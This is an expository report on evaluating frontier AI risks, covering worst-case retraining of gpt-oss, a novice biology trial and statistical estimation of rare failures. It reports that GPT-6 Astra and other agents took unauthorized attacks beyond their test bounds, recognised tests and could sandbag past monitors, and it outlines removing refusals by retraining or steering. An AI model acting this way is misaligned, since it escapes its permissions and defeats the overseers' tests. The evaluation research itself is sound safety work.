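Retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights. Earlier developers had often reported how frequently an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. It then retrained the larger of the two models as that adversary would.

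OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. It then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and expert material, and for cybersecurity, with hacking exercises. It ran the same tests before and after the training.

In biology, the difference was large on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the retrained version outscored human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This is a concern for an open-weight release because an attacker could do both without training the model further in biology.

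The cybersecurity training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and every model tested scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Other methods of raising its scores added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

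The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. The retrained model was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, though by small margins. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison. Those models would probably have scored higher if retrained, so the study may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added. gpt-oss's own scores could also have been too low, because the training data were limited and the tools were simple. OpenAI was testing its own product, although the non-profit SecureBio helped run additional biology tests and found the retrained model about as capable as o3.

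The study's reassuring findings about hacking applied to models from mid-2025. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers need volunteers to measure how much a model helps a person, because tests of the model alone cannot show this. The number of volunteers required can be discouragingly large.

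*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, the largest public one of its kind. Most participants were undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

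Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hindered. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access modestly reducing the chance of success, not affecting it, or more than doubling it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned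 one. Records of partial progress also suggest a benefit, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The trial combined ordinary and worst-case conditions. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some answers, but the users were novices with four hours of training in how to use AI. Two in five of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models also often gave users wrong DNA sequences, errors that more experienced users might have noticed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. A proper tail-risk test would add better-trained users and newer models with specialized tools.

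### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups because success rates were lower than expected. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the low rate they found, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

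The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell a success rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent:

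n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

The trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in all, which is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their participants each had 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial of that size on the same schedule would take about 134,000 hours of laboratory time. Smaller effects require far more people to detect, with almost 1,470 per group needed to distinguish 5 percent from 7.5 percent, compared with about 72 to distinguish 5 percent from 20 percent.

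A null result in a small trial rules out large effects on the people and models tested, but not smaller ones. Whether smaller effects matter depends on how widely the model is used. If 1,000 people a year attempted something harmful, an increase in their success rate from 5 to 10 percent would mean 50 more successes, but most trials with 75 people per group would not detect the increase. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" should also state the smallest uplift its trial was likely to detect.

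Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by scoring intermediate steps, which more participants reach. But completing an early step is further removed from harm, and any advantage the model gives participants there may disappear by the final step. Tests without human participants are much easier to repeat, but they leave out the person whose abilities the model might increase.

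### Reading the two results together

Before the tests begin, the developer should decide what counts as a low or a high score on each test, based on what would change its decision. The two tests then have four possible combined outcomes.

| Baseline test | Tail-risk test | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The harm did not appear under any condition tested. This is reassuring only if the tail-risk test was demanding. | Check that extra effort no longer raises the score. If so, proceed on this scenario and set a date for retesting. |
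| Low | High | The model can contribute to the harm, but safeguards, cost or lack of skill prevent it in ordinary use. | Find the barrier that matters, strengthen it or restrict access, and estimate how many people could get past it. |
| High | High | Ordinary use is enough to produce the harm. | Hold back the release or the function responsible, repair it and repeat both tests. |
| High | Low | The results conflict, because a skilled adversary can usually do whatever an ordinary user can. | Look for scoring errors, damage from retraining or deliberate underperformance before relying on either result. |

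A high baseline with a low tail-risk score is occasionally genuine. For example, ordinary users may follow a dangerous mistake that an expert would recognize, so a test with experts would miss the harm.

A low baseline with a high tail-risk score is the hardest outcome to act on, because a tail-risk result is conditional. It shows what happens if the worst conditions hold, and it contains no information about how often they do. Let H be the harm being tested for and W the worst-case conditions. Then:

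P(H) = P(H|W) × P(W) + P(H|not W) × P(not W)

The tail-risk test estimates P(H|W), and the baseline test estimates P(H|not W) if all other use resembles the baseline. Neither estimates P(W), so the same two scores are compatible with different overall rates. Suppose the tail-risk score is 30 percent and the baseline score is 0.1 percent. If the worst conditions hold in one use out of 10,000, the overall rate is about 0.103 percent, and almost all of it comes from ordinary use. If they hold in one use out of 100, the rate is about 0.4 percent, and three-quarters of it comes from use under those conditions.

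P(W) can also change quickly. Adversaries deliberately look for the worst conditions, and once someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, many others can use it. With an open-weight model, anyone with the skill to retrain it can remove the refusals. Those people would then be using the model under the tail-risk conditions, so the developer should give the tail-risk score much more weight.

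### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published results in September 2026. Researchers gave the model difficult hacking exercises and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. They were testing whether the model would go outside the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. It did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The exercises were simulated, so the attacks reached no real systems.

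OpenAI's evidence about ordinary use points in the opposite direction. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model continue them in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated office coding (OpenAI) | 73 of 54,218 tasks (0.135%) | 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%) |
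| Supply-chain attacks completed in hacking exercises (AISI) | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

Astra looks about twice as safe as its predecessor by the first measure and more than four times as dangerous by the second. Both findings can be true, but the tests differ in their tasks and scoring as well as their conditions, so dividing 29.2 by 0.063 would not show how much the worst-case conditions increase the risk. To measure that, someone would have to rerun AISI's exercises with the classifiers on and with ordinary tasks of the same kind. Astra's higher score may also partly reflect skill, since a less capable model could attempt an attack and fail to complete it, although AISI found that Astra engaged in more attack activity generally.

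Small changes to the test had large effects. OpenAI's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs of AISI's test, or 12 percent. The instructions in those runs did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the limits more explicit, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. A developer could use that finding to improve its standard instructions, but it would be wrong to quote 29.2, 12 or 0.4 percent as the rate at which Astra attacks outside systems.

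Another worst-case test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them its hardest hacking problems, with cyber safeguards turned off, and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's findings clearly show that it would not, at least in simulations. A single tail-risk test covers only some bad conditions, so a developer that relies on one may happen to choose a test that its model passes.

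OpenAI released Astra with additional protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model with this level of skill needs safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorized actions. This is a reasonable response to a low baseline and a high tail-risk score, but the release decision then depends on the safeguards, so the developer has to test those under attack too.

### When a tail-risk score is too low

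A tail-risk score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may fail a task that it could have done if the testers had found the right approach. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

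The Zero Energy test shows how quickly models can pass a supposed upper limit. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities and said that larger budgets, better software or a human guide might improve them.

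But the models' success in the real world could fall below the lower bound measured in the simulation, because three conditions made the simulated task easier. A configuration error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, the network had no security team to respond to an attack, and the testers had turned off one of the standard Windows protections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

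Testers can make a low score more convincing through capability elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. They can plot the success rate against the computing budget and the number of attempts. A low score is better evidence if the curve has levelled off, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out mostly reflects the budget. On two of the biology tests of gpt-oss, for example, scores did not improve when OpenAI had the model answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer. A method that nobody tried could still raise the score, so a second team can work independently to look for one.

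### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

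A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, which makes the measured rate too low. The opposite might have happened in AISI's supply-chain test. Astra often considered that its surroundings could be simulated, and it might have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt. That would make the result weaker evidence about real systems. But models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorized actions. If Astra can make the same mistake, it might also attack a real system that it believes is simulated.

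Testers can look in the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, then see whether the result changes without those runs. In OpenAI's coding simulation, 9.6 percent of Astra's runs contained such signs, compared with 2.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed them, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This check helps, but it misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models and, when instructed, could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. A low score on a dangerous task might therefore be deliberate, even if testers have no evidence that a model has underperformed this way unprompted.

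More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks and asked another model to pick the genuine record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. That model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart.

### Differences between the tested and released versions

Outside testers usually examine a model before the developer has finished it. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Adding safeguards later does not invalidate a tail-risk test, since that test measured the model's ability without them, but a baseline test should include them.

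The product can also become more powerful after the tests. Twenty-six days after releasing Astra, on September 29, OpenAI updated the system card to cover a new line of always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously has more time, tools and opportunities to act than the same model answering single requests. Developers should record which version and tools each test used, repeat a short set of tests on the final version, and run both the baseline and tail-risk tests again when they add a tool or a new kind of access.

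### Containing worst-case tests

A worst-case test combines a capable model with weak safeguards, so it can cause the harm it is meant to measure. Retrained models need protection from theft, and OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss. In biology, researchers can replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, as Hong and colleagues did, but the results show less about the real threat.

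AISI learned about the containment problem from its own tests in July 2026, the same month as the breach at Hugging Face. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had left the internet on so the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers, and had disabled the cyber classifiers of the OpenAI model involved, as OpenAI explains. The agents were allowed to attack only the simulated networks, but AISI found 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet, some directed at real people and organizations, according to its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

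AISI responded by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop a run immediately, and reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint, according to SecurityBrief UK. AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the internet off. However, an agent that cannot download tools may score lower than a real attacker's agent would. Testers can supply copies of common tools and imitation websites inside the test environment, but any flaws in the imitations give the model another way to recognise the test.

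## Estimating rare model failures from a limited number of tests

Testers can sample the event itself only in scenario A, a seriously harmful answer in ordinary traffic. Suppose they draw 3,000 random queries from realistic traffic, check every answer and find nothing harmful. The failure rate could still be well above zero, but this result limits how high it can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

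If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model never fails in n independent tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a set of n tests would include at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, so the bound is not a best guess.

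With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so 100 million queries could still produce up to 100,000 failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, and testers need about 474 million tests to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to remove that failure, the earlier tests were not run on the new model, so strictly the count starts again.

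A large developer could generate answers to 300 million queries, which is about seven hours of traffic at a billion queries a day, but checking them is harder. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms, which people would have to review. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, because finding no failures then limits only the rate of failures the judge can recognise.

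### Forecasting from per-query failure probabilities

The rule of three treats every refusal alike, although the model might refuse one query every time and comply with another once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) accounts for this difference by estimating each query's failure probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that query is the unwanted output. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper studies how the highest probabilities increase with the number of queries.

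The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the expected traffic, and estimate the failure probability pᵢ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit, so any forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. The tenth highest of 1,000 has S = 0.01.
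4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln S = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The last step gives:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p\*(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Here p\*(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n reaches, and it serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. (The formula for ψ(n) printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)

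The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the chance of floods larger than any they have measured. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in a large sample approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1 percent have failure probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the top 0.1 percent of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then fail about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. Testers who took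 one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

The same line also supports a forecast of how many queries exceed a chosen failure probability, and of the chance that at least one harmful output appears when every query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when each query is very unlikely to fail. If 100 million queries each independently have a one in 100 million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

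### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries trying to obtain them. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both on these queries. The second behaviour was choosing a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For this, they tested a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model.

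They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 inputs and compared its forecasts with results on 10,000 to 90,000 inputs for the worst case and up to 500,000 for the chance of any harmful output. They also made forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts both methods' average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

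| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability, dangerous substances | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, dangerous substances (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 300 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

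Forecasts for the worst query missed by an average factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of 10.

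The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme value method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34 percent of the time. The bell-curve method did so 72 percent of the time, because it infers the extremes from typical queries.

In most of the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, or a key word in it, which takes only a single pass through the model. But a model can express the same instructions in many ways, so this probability is lower than the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts for the worst query were then typically off by a factor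 of only 1.5, and were right three times in four about whether any query would fail more than half the time. This is the most encouraging result for scenario A because the measurement is closest to what a user would see, though finding the key word in an answer doesn't prove that the instructions work.

### Lowering the cost of sampling

Sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute. Estimating the failure rate of a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts requires tens of thousands of answers, and the forecast requires such an estimate for many queries.

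Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often repeated sampling produces harmful answers that a single answer would not show. They drew 10,000 answers from each of five small open-weight models to each of 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without trying to bypass the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 answers, it did so at least once for 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 percent to 27.1 percent. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 63.9 percent, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between it and Llama.

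To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model that fails often, sample its answers, and correct for the fact that the original model would seldom have given them. The estimate from k answers is:

(1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P(xᵢ) ÷ U(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if a judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and U(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version does. Suppose the unsafe version gives 500 answers, 100 of them harmful, and was 10,000 times as likely as the original model to give each harmful one. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 50,000.

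The researchers create the unsafe version with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it processes text, called activations. They compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then remove part of that direction from the activations. Removing too much makes the unsafe version so different from the original that a few answers with huge weights dominate the result. The researchers therefore blend the two versions, or let the original finish an answer that the unsafe version began, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

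With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force counts from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force counting to reach the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions. The reduction in samples was largest where the fault was rarest.

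The method's smallest estimates have much weaker support. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no brute-force failures from the comparison, yet one of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. Nobody has checked an estimate this small, and it would be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

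Testers also need access to the model's weights, which developers have and outside testers often lack. The experiments used single questions put to small models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but have not tested either extension.

### The worst of n unseen queries

Cheaper estimates allow testers to measure enough queries to ask how bad the worst unseen one might be. Let F(t) be the share of queries whose failure probability is at or below a limit t. If n future queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that all of them stay within the limit is F(t) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

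Chance that the worst of n queries exceeds t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 99.99 percent of queries are within the limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 10 percent for 1,000 queries, 63 percent for 10,000 and over 99.99 percent for 100,000.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on rewritten requests. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, and estimated the failure probability of each of the 7,725 resulting queries. They used a random 30 percent of these queries as the test set to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent, and report that the predictions were reliable at different limits.

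This was an easy test of the formula. The random split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets, so the "unseen" queries closely resembled the tested ones, and there were only a little more than twice as many unseen queries as tested ones. The formula is also very sensitive to F(t) when few test queries come near the limit. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries had exceeded the limit, up to 0.13 percent of all queries could still have exceeded it, by the rule of three. For the remaining 5,400 or so queries, the formula would then give a probability anywhere from 0 to 99.9 percent. To narrow that range, testers have to assume a shape for the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

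The wording of a query also greatly affected the estimates. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 19 percent for the worst of the question's 25 paraphrases. A developer that tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore misjudge the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

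### Estimating failures without triggering them

Both methods need a query or altered model that produces the failure, or at least gives it a measurable probability. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes using the model's internal structure instead to calculate the probability of a rare output. One reason is that a model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. If such a model misjudged its situation on one in a trillion inputs, testers would never find that input, but a calculation might still show that the model was riskier than a harmless one.

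The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose analysts discover that a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. They can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 1 in 10¹⁸. They would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate that rate by waiting for the catastrophe itself.

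The calculation assumes independence, and the center's counterexample shows how that assumption can fail. In the example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time doesn't track where the first answer came from, so it treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement.

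Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the center's first experiments on language models. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They compared two methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Extrapolation from the model's activations, the center's preferred approach, needs no triggering input. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best.

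Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, in the rarest cases, the search often finds no triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero. The older activation method avoids zeros by splitting each observed activation into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns 1,000 observations into a million artificial ones. It tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats the parts as independent.

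The new method replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. It finds the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates similar ones, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it usually overestimated. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may therefore prefer a less accurate estimator if it tends to overestimate the probability of failure.

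The Alignment Research Center has moved to simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random, untrained weights. The algorithm passes an approximate description of all possible inputs through the network without running it on any of them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, it in some cases estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), reports that naive sampling performed worse in that range than always answering zero.

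These networks are untrained, so they contain none of the structure that would make a real model dangerous. The center acknowledges that the method must work on trained networks before it has any practical use. It expects to need some form of advice, updated throughout training, about which patterns in the network matter. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* called one step of an earlier plan "extremely hard", but according to a later reply there, the current plan probably doesn't need that step. The center's executive director describes the programme as "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

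Even a working estimator would need a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. The center proposes using a second AI system to check the first one's outputs, but admits it does not know how to build one that is reliable enough. The estimated probability will leave out any harmful outputs that the checker never recognises. For scenario A in 2026, a developer can use sampling and forecasts but cannot yet calculate a frontier model's failure rate from its weights.

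### When the forecasts stop holding

Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries from the same source as the ones they had measured, but the source can change after release. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a type missing from the test, such as a new language or business use, and the model fails on 1 percent of those, they alone add one failure per million queries. That is 100 times the rate that 300 million failure-free tests on the old traffic seemed to rule out. Checking the forecast against a later month's queries can reveal the problem.

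The tail may also change shape beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion a day has to extrapolate over six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has a billion checked answers to compare with the forecast. A straight line also has no ceiling, so with enough queries it predicts near-certain failure for some query, even if the model doesn't know the dangerous information. The forecast could also be too low, because a small group of unusual queries could make the tail rise faster than a line fitted to the ten highest test scores. If the forecast changes greatly when testers fit the line to the top 20 scores instead, they shouldn't rely on it.

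Attackers do not choose queries at random, so the assumption of random draws does not hold for them. An attacker can reword a refused request, keep the version that comes closest to working and try again. If a query produces a harmful answer 1.7 percent of the time, asking it 100 times has about an 82 percent chance of producing at least one. If the attacker publishes a query that works, it becomes far more common than it was in the test data. Forecasts from random queries therefore apply to ordinary traffic, and the worst-case tests described earlier are needed to assess deliberate attacks.

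A harmful output also does not always cause harm, because the user may already know the information, may not act on it, or may try and fail. Estimating how likely these outcomes are requires a risk model.

### Why testing alone cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced a similar problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

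Testing a single chatbot answer takes less time than a flight, so 300 million trials are conceivable for scenario A. Agents that work for hours are slower to test, as aircraft are. If each run takes an hour, 300 million runs take about 34,000 years of running time, or more than three years on 10,000 copies, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record predicts. If engineers start with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is:

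t ÷ (t + s)

When the two periods are equal (s = t), the chance is only 50 percent. By the same rule, 3,000 clean test queries give an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, but only about a 0.003 percent chance that the next 100 million will be.

Engineers can claim more than a test alone supports only if they already had good reason to trust the system. Suppose they want to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. They must begin with evidence equivalent to about 999,000 failure-free hours, and the test adds almost nothing. For aircraft software, that evidence might come from simple design, mathematical proof or a long record with similar systems. A frontier model has no comparable proof, and its predecessors' record may not apply to new abilities. The Alignment Research Center is trying to derive such evidence from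 the model's structure.

Another way to claim high reliability is to combine two less reliable barriers. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one query in 100,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer reaches a user once in 100 million queries. Butler and Finelli rejected this argument for software unless someone has shown that the failures are independent. They cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

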